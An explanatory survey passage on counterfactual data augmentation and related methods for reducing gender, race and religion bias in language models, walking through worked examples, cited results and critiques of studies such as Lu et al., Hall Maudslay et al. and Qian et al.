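A coreference system, for example, trains on both "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she". The pronoun refers to the doctor in both sentences, so its gender no longer helps the system find the right answer. A language model doesn't need separate answers, so the script only adds the swapped text to the corpus.

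With part-of-speech tags, the script can correctly turn "Her teacher was proud of her" into "His teacher was proud of him". The word "his" is ambiguous too, because it should become "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book is his".

Lu and colleagues tested two neural coreference systems. They measured bias as the absolute difference between the scores for linking a job to "he" and to "she", averaged over jobs. CDA lowered this bias from 3.00 to 1.03 in one system and from 2.95 to 0.93 in the other, and F1 changed by 0.2 points or less.

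They also trained a small language model on 36,718 sentences from Wikipedia, about a fifth of which contained a gendered word. They measured bias as the average difference between the logarithms of a job's probability after openings like "He is a" and "She is a". In the untreated model it was 0.054, meaning a job was about 5.5 per cent more likely after one pronoun than after the other. Swapping every listed word reduced the bias to 0.008, a drop of 85 per cent. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, rose only from 83.4 to 83.6. The test favours the method because its paired sentences differ by exactly the words that the script swapped in the training text.

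### Swaps that preserve or strengthen a bias

The reduction was much smaller, 46 per cent, when Lu and colleagues applied their rule against swapping words that refer to a named person.

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It’s All in the Name*, argue that the rule can even strengthen a bias. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and then calls him "he", the script copies the passage unchanged, and the corpus now links "he" with "executive" twice. Doubling alone doesn't change the proportions, because the rest of the corpus doubles too. The proportions depend on who has a name:

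new share of "he" = old share + (unnamed women − unnamed men) / (2 × all mentions).

Suppose a corpus mentions 100 executives, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". If half of each group are named, the copy turns the 40 unnamed men into women and the 10 unnamed women into men, and repeats the rest. Adding the copy to the corpus lowers the share of "he" from 80 to 65 per cent. If all the men are named and none of the women are, the copy repeats the 80 men and turns the 20 women into men. The combined corpus then has 180 executives with "he" and 20 with "she", which raises the share of "he" to 90 per cent.

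Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that their variant, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), would at least not reinforce such a bias, because it adds no copies. In this example it would do no better, because the 80 named men stay men, about half of the 20 unnamed women become men, and the share of "he" is again 90 per cent on average.

A badly chosen pair can also preserve a stereotype. The dictionary of Lu and colleagues pairs "manager" with "manageress", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this maintains a male reading of a word that now applies to everyone. Suppose that 70 managers in a corpus occur with "he" and 30 with "she". The script changes the pronoun and the title together, so the copy contains "manageress" 70 times with "she" and 30 times with "he". "Manager" still occurs with "he" 70 per cent of the time. The word list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy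 in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) still includes this pair.

### Pairing first names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues replaced the rule about named people with the Names Intervention, which swaps first names along with the other words. Tom, for example, gets a woman's name, so the script can swap every gendered pronoun without working out which ones refer to him.

They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from American social security records. Each name is a point whose coordinates are the number of people of its main gender who have it and the number of people of the other gender who do. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for matching two sets, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. The table shows the distances for six names with invented counts, in thousands.

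| | Mary (56, 0) | Clara (42, 0) | Taylor (37, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| James (44, 0) | 12.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| Henry (36, 0) | 20.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Casey (40, 24) | 28.8 | 24.1 | 5.0 |

Casey and Taylor, for example, are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. The best of the six possible pairings matches James with Mary, Henry with Clara and Casey with Taylor, for a total distance of 12 + 6 + 5 = 23. Matching James with Clara, the closest pair, leaves Henry with Mary and raises the total to 2 + 20 + 5 = 27.

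The method needs to match names on both frequency and how strongly they are associated with one gender. If it matched on frequency alone, it would pair Henry with Taylor and Casey with Clara. A man called Taylor would then become Henry, which is still a male name, while the pronouns around him changed to "she". If the method ignored frequency, it might pair James with a rare name such as Sybil. Most Sybils in the edited corpus would then come from passages originally about men, and the name itself would become a sign of male contexts.

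The script uses named entity recognition to tell names such as Rose and Mark from ordinary words. Any name it misses keeps its original gender, even when the pronouns around it change.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues prefer CDS to CDA because duplicated text has unusual statistics. For example, almost every word occurs an even number of times, and the vocabulary is too small for the length of the text. Tokpo and Calders, in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out that no experiment had shown that these statistics matter. In Hall Maudslay and colleagues' own tests, CDS usually scored a little better than CDA, but many of the differences were not significant. Training is faster with CDS because the model has half as much text to learn from.

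### Results for word vectors

In their 2019 experiments, Hall Maudslay and colleagues used word2vec, an older kind of model that learns one fixed vector per word. They trained it on Gigaword, a large collection of news text, and on Wikipedia. The table gives the effect sizes on WEAT, which tests associations between word vectors.

| Training text | Maths and art, Gigaword | Career and family, Gigaword | Maths and art, Wikipedia | Career and family, Wikipedia |
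|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.64 | 1.88 |
| CDA, all listed words | 0.67 | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.87 |
| CDA, named people exempt | 1.16 | 1.77 | 1.52 | 1.84 |
| CDS, named people exempt | 0.96 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 1.87 |
| CDA with names | −0.49 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 1.65 |
| CDS with names | −0.19 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.65 |

On Gigaword, CDA lost most of its effect on the association of men with mathematics when it exempted named people, much as it had in Lu and colleagues' language model. On Wikipedia, swapping gendered words but not names had little effect, with or without the exemption.

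Swapping only pronouns and nouns left the result of the career and family test unchanged, as expected, because the test represents gender by first names. Swapping names lowered the effect size but left it highly significant in both corpora, even though the test uses common names. Names that the swap missed could account for some of the remaining effect. The training program also put all words in lower case, so it treated Bill, one of the test's eight male names, as the same word as a bill that a company pays.

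Editing the vectors directly, with the 5,000 names as additional pairs, did better on this test. The effect size was 0.59 on Gigaword and 0.85 on Wikipedia, and neither was significant at the 1 per cent level. But vector editing removed legitimate knowledge of gender. On analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", even the best version was wrong 27 per cent of the time on Gigaword, compared with 9 per cent for untreated vectors. CDA and CDS made fewer mistakes than the untreated vectors.

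Swapping names also had some effect on words that aren't gendered themselves. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender in the original vectors and tested how clearly they still separated into a male and a female cluster. CDS with names reduced this separation by 58 per cent on Gigaword and 39 per cent on Wikipedia. But a classifier trained on some of the formerly biased words predicted the original gender association of others with 88.9 per cent accuracy on Wikipedia.

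### Languages with grammatical gender

In many languages, changing a noun's gender requires changing the words that agree with it. The Spanish for "the German engineer is very skilled" is "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" for a man and "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman. A script that swaps only the noun produces "el ingeniera alemán", which is ungrammatical.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, change a noun's gender and the words that must agree with it in four steps. A parser works out which words depend on which and labels each with its grammatical gender and number. A script then changes the gender label of one noun that refers to a person. A statistical model decides which other labels must change, and a final program writes each word in its new form.

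The model in the third step scores a complete set of labels m₁, m₂ and so on as

P(labels) ∝ Π φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ),

where the product runs over the links between words. The factor ψ measures how well the labels of two linked words agree, and the model learns it from grammatically annotated text. The factor φ is α, a number greater than 1, if a word keeps its old label and 1 if it doesn't, so the model changes no more than it has to.

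Suppose ψ is 10 when an article matches its noun and 1 when it doesn't, and α is 2.7. Once the noun is "ingeniera", keeping "el" scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7 and changing it to "la" scores 1 × 10 = 10. The change has a probability of 10/12.7, or 79 per cent, so the model makes it. The Spanish verb "es" has no gender and stays as it is, but a Hebrew verb might have to change.

Native speakers swapped 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. The method produced the right word form about 90 per cent of the time in Spanish and 87 per cent in Hebrew. It found only about 74 per cent of the labels that should change in Spanish and 62 per cent in Hebrew, though simple hand-written rules found far fewer. The method is particularly error-prone with nouns joined by "and". In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), both nouns describe one man, but two joined nouns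 often describe different people, so the method may leave "escritor" masculine when it makes "ingeniero" feminine.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages. Their swaps reduced gender stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. In one Spanish example, the model trained on the original text gave the phrase for a good male engineer about 41 times the probability of the phrase for a good female engineer. The ratio was 7 after their swaps and 47 after simple word swaps. The simple swaps also led the model to favor bad grammar, giving "el ingeniera bueno" about twice the probability of the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

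Researchers still use simple swaps in smaller languages. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, translated an English dictionary into 193 Maltese pairs and found grammatical errors in 25.5 per cent of a sample of 200 swapped sentences. After further training on the original and swapped text, the CrowS-Pairs score of BERTu, a Maltese version of BERT, fell from 55.4 to 49.2, where 50 is ideal. A multilingual model's score went from 51.2 to 48.8, which is no closer to 50. These scores appear to cover all nine types of bias in CrowS-Pairs, so they are a weak measure of gender bias. Galea and Borg report that bias fell on both of their measures for the English models too, but in their table English BERT's average SEAT score rises from 0.62 to 0.75.

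The Maltese and Spanish experiments lack a control in which a finished model is trained further on unswapped text. *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution*, a bachelor's thesis by Nastas (2025), includes one. She trained one copy of BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, further on 619 stories told by children, and another on the same stories after CDS with names. Each model then chose between a male and a female word in 100 sentences about princes, parents and jobs.

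The model trained on swapped stories was less biased than BERTje in 56 sentences and more biased in 44, a difference that could easily be chance. The model trained on the original stories was less biased in 62, which would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Nastas suggests that the children's stories were already less stereotyped than adult text, and that swapping may have turned some of their unconventional heroines into conventional male heroes. Her script also made mistakes such as "de meisje" for "het meisje" (the girl), because it changed the noun but not the article.

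### Models that write the swaps

Dictionary-based swapping changes only the words in the dictionary. The one by Hall Maudslay and colleagues lacks "himself" and "herself", so a sentence about Laura teaching herself to program becomes one about Anthony teaching "herself". Tokpo and Calders trained a model to make the swaps instead.

Pairs of original and correctly swapped texts for training the generator were hard to find. To create them, the researchers first used a dictionary to swap gendered words in Wikipedia text. One language model then detected words that looked out of place, such as "Spinster" in "Spinster of Science", and another replaced them. A classifier discarded any text whose gender had not changed. The generator learned to turn the originals into the corrected versions, with an additional penalty when its output kept the original gender.

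Tokpo and Calders tested the generator on 21,499 biographies from Bias in Bios. They sorted the jobs into male- and female-dominated ones and chose a sample in which gender and job were more closely linked than usual. The gap in true positive rates between men and women was 10.5 points with the original text, 6.5 with dictionary swaps, 4.5 when the dictionary included names, and 4.3 with the generator. Adding names to the dictionary therefore reduced the gap far more than then replacing the dictionary with the generator. In a test of detecting toxic online comments, dictionary swaps with names did better than the generator on both true and false positives.

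The generator fixes many grammatical errors but can change facts that have nothing to do with gender. When Amy becomes Frank, it keeps her Bachelor of Science but changes her Bachelor of Nursing to a Master of Nursing. It also changes the cookbook title "Eat This Again" to "Eat That Again". Both the generator and the dictionary change the title of the children's book "King Bob's New Clothes" to "Queen Lula's New Clothes", a book that doesn't exist.

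More fluent swaps do not guarantee a fairer model. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier's accuracy differed by 7.2 points between men and women before any treatment. Rewrites by a large language model reduced the gap to 1.9 points, but simple pronoun swaps reduced it to 0.7.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, give a language model a smaller role. It chooses the replacement word from a list in 80 per cent of cases, and the script chooses at random in the rest to keep some variety. The model then checks that the result is grammatical and plausible. The researchers combined these swaps with a stereotype filter and fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the edited text, but the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. Görge and colleagues also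 criticise earlier studies for ignoring the effect of fine-tuning itself, the same effect that Nastas found in Dutch.

### Context-CDA

Further training on swapped sentences can make a model worse at language. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to the difference between short, mechanically swapped sentences and the model's pretraining text. Their method, Context-CDA, first swaps the gendered words in a corpus of news commentary. A larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context.

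The next step removes sentences that might confuse the smaller model. The program samples several rephrasings of each sentence, groups those that imply each other, and adds up the probabilities within each group. The spread across the groups is called semantic entropy. It is zero if all the samples mean the same thing, and ln 2, or 0.69, if they divide evenly between two meanings. Parihar and colleagues discard the 30 per cent of sentences with the highest entropy and fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

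| Model | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) | ICAT (ideal 100) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 60.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.2 | 77.5 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.3 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 66.0 | 50.8 |

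After plain CDA, BERT preferred a meaningless option in about 32 of 100 comparisons, up from 20. Context-CDA's main achievement was avoiding nearly all of this damage. Its effect on bias was modest. BERT's stereotype score fell by 2.2 points, about a fifth of its distance from 50. GPT-2's fell by 7, but plain CDA alone achieved most of that reduction. On Bias in Bios, models trained with Context-CDA recognised occupations about as well as those trained with plain CDA.

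Something other than swapping may have damaged BERT's language ability. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a small model trained from scratch on swapped text predicted language almost as well as one trained on the original. Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned their models for many passes through one narrow corpus, and Context-CDA began to beat plain CDA on bias only after about 75 passes. They did not fine-tune a model on the same news text without swaps, or on Llama's rephrasings of unswapped sentences. Either comparison could show whether the swaps, the repetition or Llama's richer text made the difference.

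Other methods had better combined (ICAT) scores. SelfDebias, which changes how a trained model chooses words without retraining it, scored 68.5 for BERT and 73.2 for GPT-2. However, its language modelling score for GPT-2 was 87.4, ten points above the untreated model's in the same table. Changing how a model chooses words is unlikely to raise that score so much, so the scores may come from different test set-ups.

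Parihar and colleagues also took the 20 words that GPT-2 rated most likely from a list of gendered words, and counted how many were male and how many were female. The untreated model skewed towards female words, with 13 female and 7 male as the most common split. Both kinds of CDA reduced this skew slightly, to 12 and 8, although the paper describes the change as a smaller skew towards male words.

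### Sentences that become false

The truth of some sentences depends on a person's gender. The table shows three edits applied to four invented examples. Scrubbing follows the rule for Bias in Bios. Tagging follows TagDebias, assuming its list includes all the gendered nouns here. Swapping uses a dictionary that includes names.

| Original | Scrubbed | Tagged | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara gave birth to her daughter in March. | _ gave birth to _ daughter in March. | PERSON gave birth to THEIR PERSON in March. | Henry gave birth to his son in March. |
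| He had surgery for prostate cancer, and his wife drove him home. | _ had surgery for prostate cancer, and _ wife drove _ home. | PERSON had surgery for prostate cancer, and THEIR PERSON drove PERSON home. | She had surgery for prostate cancer, and her husband drove her home. |
| Queen Victoria ruled Britain for 63 years, and her son succeeded her. | Queen _ ruled Britain for 63 years, and _ son succeeded _. | PERSON PERSON ruled Britain for 63 years, and THEIR PERSON succeeded PERSON. | King Edmund ruled Britain for 63 years, and his daughter succeeded him. |
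| New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. | New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. | New Zealand gave PERSON the vote in 1893. | New Zealand gave men the vote in 1893. |

Tagging handles the two medical sentences best. The tagged versions are still true, though vaguer, and they keep the grammar that scrubbing breaks. Swapping makes men give birth as often as women in the edited corpus. Transgender men can give birth and transgender women can have prostate cancer, but far less often than they do in the edited corpus, and a model that learned those rates could give worse medical answers. Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge the problem for words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus", which have no counterpart to swap in.

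Tagging removes gender from the historical sentences, whose meaning depends on it. A reader of the tagged suffrage sentence would conclude that nobody in New Zealand could vote before 1893. Scrubbing leaves that sentence intact because "women" isn't on its list, but it deletes Queen Victoria's name from the sentence about her. Lu and colleagues' rule would leave Victoria's title and pronouns unchanged, but it would turn her son into a daughter because the sentence doesn't name him, so the sentence would still be false.

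Görge and colleagues skip sentences that contain a year or certain political and historical keywords, which would leave the suffrage sentence unchanged. The medical sentences contain neither, so only the language model's final check could catch them. Context-CDA's filter wouldn't reliably catch them either, because semantic entropy measures whether a sentence has a clear meaning, and "Henry gave birth to his son in March" does. Parihar and colleagues suggest adding a fact-checking program in future work.

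Skipping sentences has the same drawback as exempting named people. If most of the politicians and generals in a corpus appear in sentences with dates, a filter that skips those sentences to keep history accurate also leaves the link between men and those jobs almost unchanged. Skipping sentences that state facts about the body is less of a problem, because "prostate" is accurate evidence of a patient's sex and has little to do with who can be a surgeon.

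## Race, occupation and identities without an opposite

A script can swap or tag references to a group only if it can find the words that reveal the group. This is fairly easy for gender in English, since most gendered words come in pairs. Fewer words reveal race or religion, and a script that swaps them has to choose among more than two groups.

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, used the same word lists as Meade and colleagues for counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). The gender list has 56 pairs, from "he" and "she" to "spokesman" and "spokeswoman". The lists for race and religion have six sets of three words each:

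| Race | Religion |
|---|---|
| black, caucasian, asian | jewish, christian, muslim |
| african, caucasian, asian | jews, christians, muslims |
| black, white, asian | torah, bible, quran |
| africa, america, asia | synagogue, church, mosque |
| africa, america, china | rabbi, priest, imam |
| africa, europe, asia | judaism, christianity, islam |

The religion list is short but fairly clean. The race list has several faults. "Black" and "white" usually describe colours, so a script might turn "a doctor in a white coat" into "a doctor in a asian coat". Some earlier word lists left both words out for this reason, but then the script misses the most common words for two large groups. "Asian" appears in three sets, so the script has no rule for choosing between "black" and "african" as its replacement. Half of the sets contain place names, and swapping these mostly changes geography, for example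 by turning "East Africa" into "East America" in a sentence about Kenya. The list has no words for Hispanic or Native American people.

Longer word lists are hard to write. Görge and colleagues, who cover five religions, accept a word only if it clearly belongs to one group and isn't a job or a trait. They also point out that English has more Christian than Buddhist vocabulary, which leaves many words without a counterpart to swap in.

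### Names, dialect and jobs

Names could fill some of the gaps in a race list, but they are uncertain evidence of race. Suppose a town has 870 White and 130 Black residents, and a name belongs to 1 per cent of the White residents and 10 per cent of the Black ones. About 9 White and 13 Black people have the name. A script that labels all of them Black would mislabel about 40 per cent of them, even though the name is ten times as common among Black residents.

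These errors matter more when someone uses the names to show that a model treats two races equally than when the aim is only to stop the model from linking the names themselves with certain jobs. Görge and colleagues keep names off their lists because, for example, a man called Markus may not be a Christian, even though the name has Christian associations.

Dialect can also reveal race, but a script can't swap it word by word. In African American English, "she be working nights" means she usually works nights, while "she working nights" means she is doing so now. Putting either sentence into another dialect requires translating the whole sentence, and there is no single word that a tag could replace.

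Occupation raises a different problem because it is the other half of the association these edits try to weaken. To break the link between surgeons and men, a corpus has to keep the word "surgeon" while varying the gender. Moslemi and Zouaq found that tagging the job instead removes the content a job classifier needs. Swapping jobs would be worse, since jobs have no opposites and the rest of the text usually fits only one of them. For example, a passage about changing a patient's dressings would make little sense if the job were changed to accountant.

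### Swapping among three groups

With more than two groups, a script needs a rule for choosing the replacement. If it chose separately for each word, a rabbi with a Torah could become an imam with a Bible, and a marriage between a Christian and a Muslim could become one between two Jews. Xie and Lukasiewicz therefore reassign all the groups in a sentence together. If a sentence mentions n of N groups, the number of possible reassignments is

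N! / (N − n)! − 1.

With three groups, this gives two reassignments for a sentence about one group and five for a sentence about two. The script keeps the original sentence and adds two randomly chosen reassignments to the corpus.

Sentences about one group end up perfectly balanced because the corpus contains all three versions, but sentences about two groups do not. For example, the corpus always contains the original sentence "The Christian was afraid of the Muslim", and each of its five alternatives has a 40 per cent chance of being added. The feared person is a Muslim in the original and in one alternative, so on average in 1.4 of the three sentences. This is 47 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in an even split.

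### What CDA achieved for race and religion

Meade and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 further on swapped Wikipedia text, adjusting all the weights. Xie and Lukasiewicz compared several kinds of training that need less computation, using similar text. Adapter tuning, which freezes the original model and trains small modules added to each layer, was the most effective for gender. The table gives the percentage of items in which each model rated the stereotype as more likely than the alternative, with 50 being ideal.

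| Model and bias | StereoSet, untreated | CDA, all weights | CDA, adapters | CrowS-Pairs, untreated | CDA, all weights | CDA, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 60.3 | 59.6 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 51.7 |
| BERT, race | 57.0 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| BERT, religion | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 62.9 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-2, gender | 62.7 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
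| GPT-2, race | 58.9 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-2, religion | 63.3 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 51.4 | 62.1 |

With adapters, all four gender scores moved towards 50. Only five of the eight scores for race and religion did, three of them by a statistically significant amount, and the adapters had to be 12 to 24 times as wide as for gender. Prompt tuning, which trains only some extra vectors placed before the text, raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 63 to 83 with religious swaps, much further from 50. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect the cause is the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more ambiguous words.

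The results of Meade and colleagues look better for race and religion than for gender, but swapping words may explain little of the improvement. Their survey also tests dropout, which trains the model further on Wikipedia sentences without swapping any words, while randomly switching off more of its internal connections than usual. GPT-2's religion score on CrowS-Pairs was 52.4 after dropout and 51.4 after CDA, a difference of one pair out of 105. Its average effect size for race on SEAT, which compares sentence vectors, fell from 0.448 to 0.162 with dropout and to 0.139 with CDA. Most of GPT-2's improvement on these tests therefore seems to come from further training on Wikipedia. The evidence for swapping is stronger in BERT, whose race score on CrowS-Pairs was 59.0 after dropout and 56.7 after CDA.

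SelfDebias, which needs no list of group words, did better than either. It prompts the model to continue a text described as discriminatory, then lowers the probability of the words the description makes more likely. In the survey by Meade and colleagues, it lowered all twelve StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores for BERT and GPT-2.

Experiments from 2025 haven't settled whether racial bias is harder to reduce than gender bias. Görge and colleagues tested gender, religion and age, but not race, and their models did not consistently improve. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on StereoSet examples and extra data generated by the language model T5. Racial bias improved the most, while gender bias on StereoSet ended up worse than in the untreated models. The paper attributes the gain to the number of race examples, and StereoSet has about four times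 as many of these as gender examples. If that is right, the weak results for race in earlier work may be due more to the training data than to any difficulty specific to race. But the result may not carry over to other text, because training on StereoSet examples tends to improve StereoSet scores.

### Learning to rewrite from people

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, replaced the dictionary with a model trained on human rewrites. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers rewrote passages from books, Wikipedia and several language datasets to change one person's gender, race or age. The resulting dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs of passages. About 70 per cent of the rewrites change gender, about 15 per cent change race and about 15 per cent change age.

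The workers could choose from six racial or ethnic groups, five age groups and three gender categories (men, women, and non-binary or unspecified). The racial groups come from the American census, which classes people of Arab descent as White. Workers also disagreed about names. When asked to make a man called Malcolm African American, some changed the name and others kept it, since Malcolm might already be Black.

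Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned BART, a model that turns one text into another, on these pairs. They call the result the perturber. It rewrites a passage, given a word in it and a target group. Given "eleven" and the target "young adult", it made an eleven-year-old narrator twenty and changed "most boys my age" to "most men my age". A dictionary would have no entry for these changes. The perturber still makes small errors, such as "A Asian Austin Powers" where the human wrote "An Asian Austin Powers".

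The perturber's rewrites scored 86.7 against the human rewrites on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Two rule-based programs scored 80.6 and 72.3. All three scores are high partly because most words in a passage don't need to change.

The researchers ran the perturber over RoBERTa's training text and trained a new model, FairBERTa, from scratch on the result. They did this with the full 160 gigabytes and with a 16-gigabyte subset. The smaller experiment is the better comparison because they trained both models themselves, whereas the larger one uses the publicly released RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of pairs of identity terms that the model treats significantly differently for HolisticBias, and the percentage of tests that found a significant association for WEAT and SEAT. Lower is better on these three measures, while the ideal CrowS-Pairs score is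 50.

| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT and SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
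| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

In the smaller experiment, the HolisticBias score fell by 45 per cent for gender but only 13 per cent for race. In the larger one, the score for race barely changed on that test and got worse on CrowS-Pairs. FairBERTa lost no accuracy on ordinary language tasks. In the smaller experiment, it averaged 83.3 per cent over six of them, the same as RoBERTa.

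The way the script chose its edits may explain part of the difference between gender and race. It split the text into passages of 256 tokens and randomly picked one word to change in each. In a passage with ten gendered words and one racial word, it would usually change gender rather than race. When Qian and colleagues later edited text for fine-tuning, they changed the sampling so that race was represented. A version of FairBERTa trained with as many racial edits as gendered ones would be a fairer test of whether swapping works for race.

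### Removing stereotypes without group words

Some researchers avoid lists of groups by targeting what stereotypes have in common. According to the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, people judge groups mainly by warmth (whether they seem friendly and trustworthy) and competence. Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2023) used this theory to address several biases at once in *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model*. Their method changes a model's vectors rather than its training text.

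It starts from an existing method that fine-tunes a model to reduce the loss

L = Σ (v(a) · v(t))²,

where a runs over group words such as "she", t runs over supposedly neutral words such as "nurse", and v is a word's vector. The loss is zero when every neutral word is at right angles to every group word. A second term limits how much the model changes overall. Omrani and colleagues replaced the group words with words for warmth and competence, such as "genuine" and "fake" or "smart" and "stupid". If a model links women to nursing partly because it represents both as warm, then moving "nurse" away from warmth should weaken the link without any mention of women.

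For BERT-large, the StereoSet stereotype score fell from 63.2 to 58.7 for gender, from 57.1 to 55.9 for race and from 59.4 to 55.5 for professions, which have no list of opposites to swap. But its race score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 60.4 to 68.6. It preferred the stereotype in about 42 more of the 516 race pairs, too many to dismiss as chance. The theory may also miss some stereotypes about race, such as the belief that African Americans are athletic, which has little to do with warmth or competence.

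Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Elephant in the Room*, examined why the approach works. They first found that the older method, which uses gender words, did damage that hardly shows up in a gender test. BERT-large's language modelling score on StereoSet, which measures how often the model ranks a meaningful option above a meaningless one, fell only from 86.5 to 84.9 on the gender items but from 84.4 to 70.6 overall. Limiting how far the neutral words could move raised the overall score to 79.3. Using warmth and competence words instead of gender words gave an overall score of 84.3, close to the original 84.4, and reduced the overall stereotype score from 58.8 to 55.6.

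Guo and colleagues argue that the method helps several groups because many neutral words carry more than one stereotype. "CEO", for example, suggests both a man and a White person. To test this, they removed from the list the neutral words most closely tied to gender, or those most closely tied to religion, and repeated the training. The results only partly support their argument. Removing the religion-related words worsened the religion score from 59.3 to 60.9. But the gender score, which was 61.1 with the full list, worsened almost as much without the religion-related words (62.2) as without the gender-related ones (62.4).

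The method still needs a list, but of neutral words instead of groups. Guo and colleagues used a list with many entries that seem chosen with gender in mind, such as "cheerleader", "makeup", "plumber" and "football". They report no separate score for race.

### The same person with another race

Even a perfect list would leave a philosophical objection to swapping race. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, criticised the usual way of defining racial discrimination in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart raised related doubts about machine learning in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). Applied to edited text, the argument goes roughly like this:

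1. A race swap is supposed to describe the same person with a different race.
2. This requires changing the person's race while everything else about them stays the same.
3. Race isn't a separate trait that someone could exchange in this way. It consists partly of a social position, which shapes where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them.
4. Changing the word "Black" to "White" therefore doesn't produce the same person with another race. It produces a description of someone else, who may be quite unusual.
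5. So comparing a model's treatment of the two descriptions doesn't measure how it treats people of different races.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Defining race as only skin colour or ancestry leaves out much of what makes discrimination harmful, including the ways a name, a neighbourhood or a school can count against someone. People who accept that definition will reject the premise, because it is easy to imagine someone's skin colour changing while the rest of the person's life stays the same.

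Suppose a model that rates job applicants takes off 5 points for the word "Black" and 10 points for a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. A Black graduate of Howard loses 15 points. When a script changes "Black" to "White", the same application loses 10, so the measured gap is 5 points. But a White applicant from most other universities would lose nothing, so the real disadvantage is 15 points, three times the measured gap. Likewise, CDA can teach the model to ignore the word "Black", but it leaves the penalty for Howard in place.

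A defender of swapping can accept all this and make a smaller claim. A swap changes a word in a text, and one can ask whether the model's answer depends on that word without imagining any person whose race has changed. Qian and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review. If "Sue's restaurant was to die for" becomes a sentence about Yitong's restaurant, a sentiment classifier should still call it positive. Their fairscore is the percentage of a classifier's answers that change when the perturber alters the input:

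fairscore = (answers that change / all answers) × 100.

RoBERTa, trained on 16 gigabytes and fine-tuned on ordinary examples, changed 4.75 per cent of its answers on average over five tasks. FairBERTa changed 4.25 per cent, and 3.39 per cent when the fine-tuning examples were also rewritten. The improvements are small, and the test somewhat favours the treated models because the same perturber generated both their training text and the test.

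This reply works for the restaurant review, where nobody's race should matter. A changed answer there is good evidence of bias, whatever race is, but an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence of fairness, because the model may react to other signs of race that the swap left in place. In other tasks, the word should matter. Some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on minorities, so a hateful comment may no longer count as hate speech after the swap changes which group it attacks. Qian and colleagues advise caution with the fairscore in such cases.

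### What "they", PERSON and "Mx" do for non-binary people

A dictionary that swaps "he" and "she" has no entry for singular "they". Suppose a corpus has 100 passages about non-binary people and 60 of them are about gender identity. CDA copies all 100 unchanged, so the proportion remains 60 per cent. The balanced corpus therefore adds no new examples of non-binary nurses or plumbers for a model to learn from.

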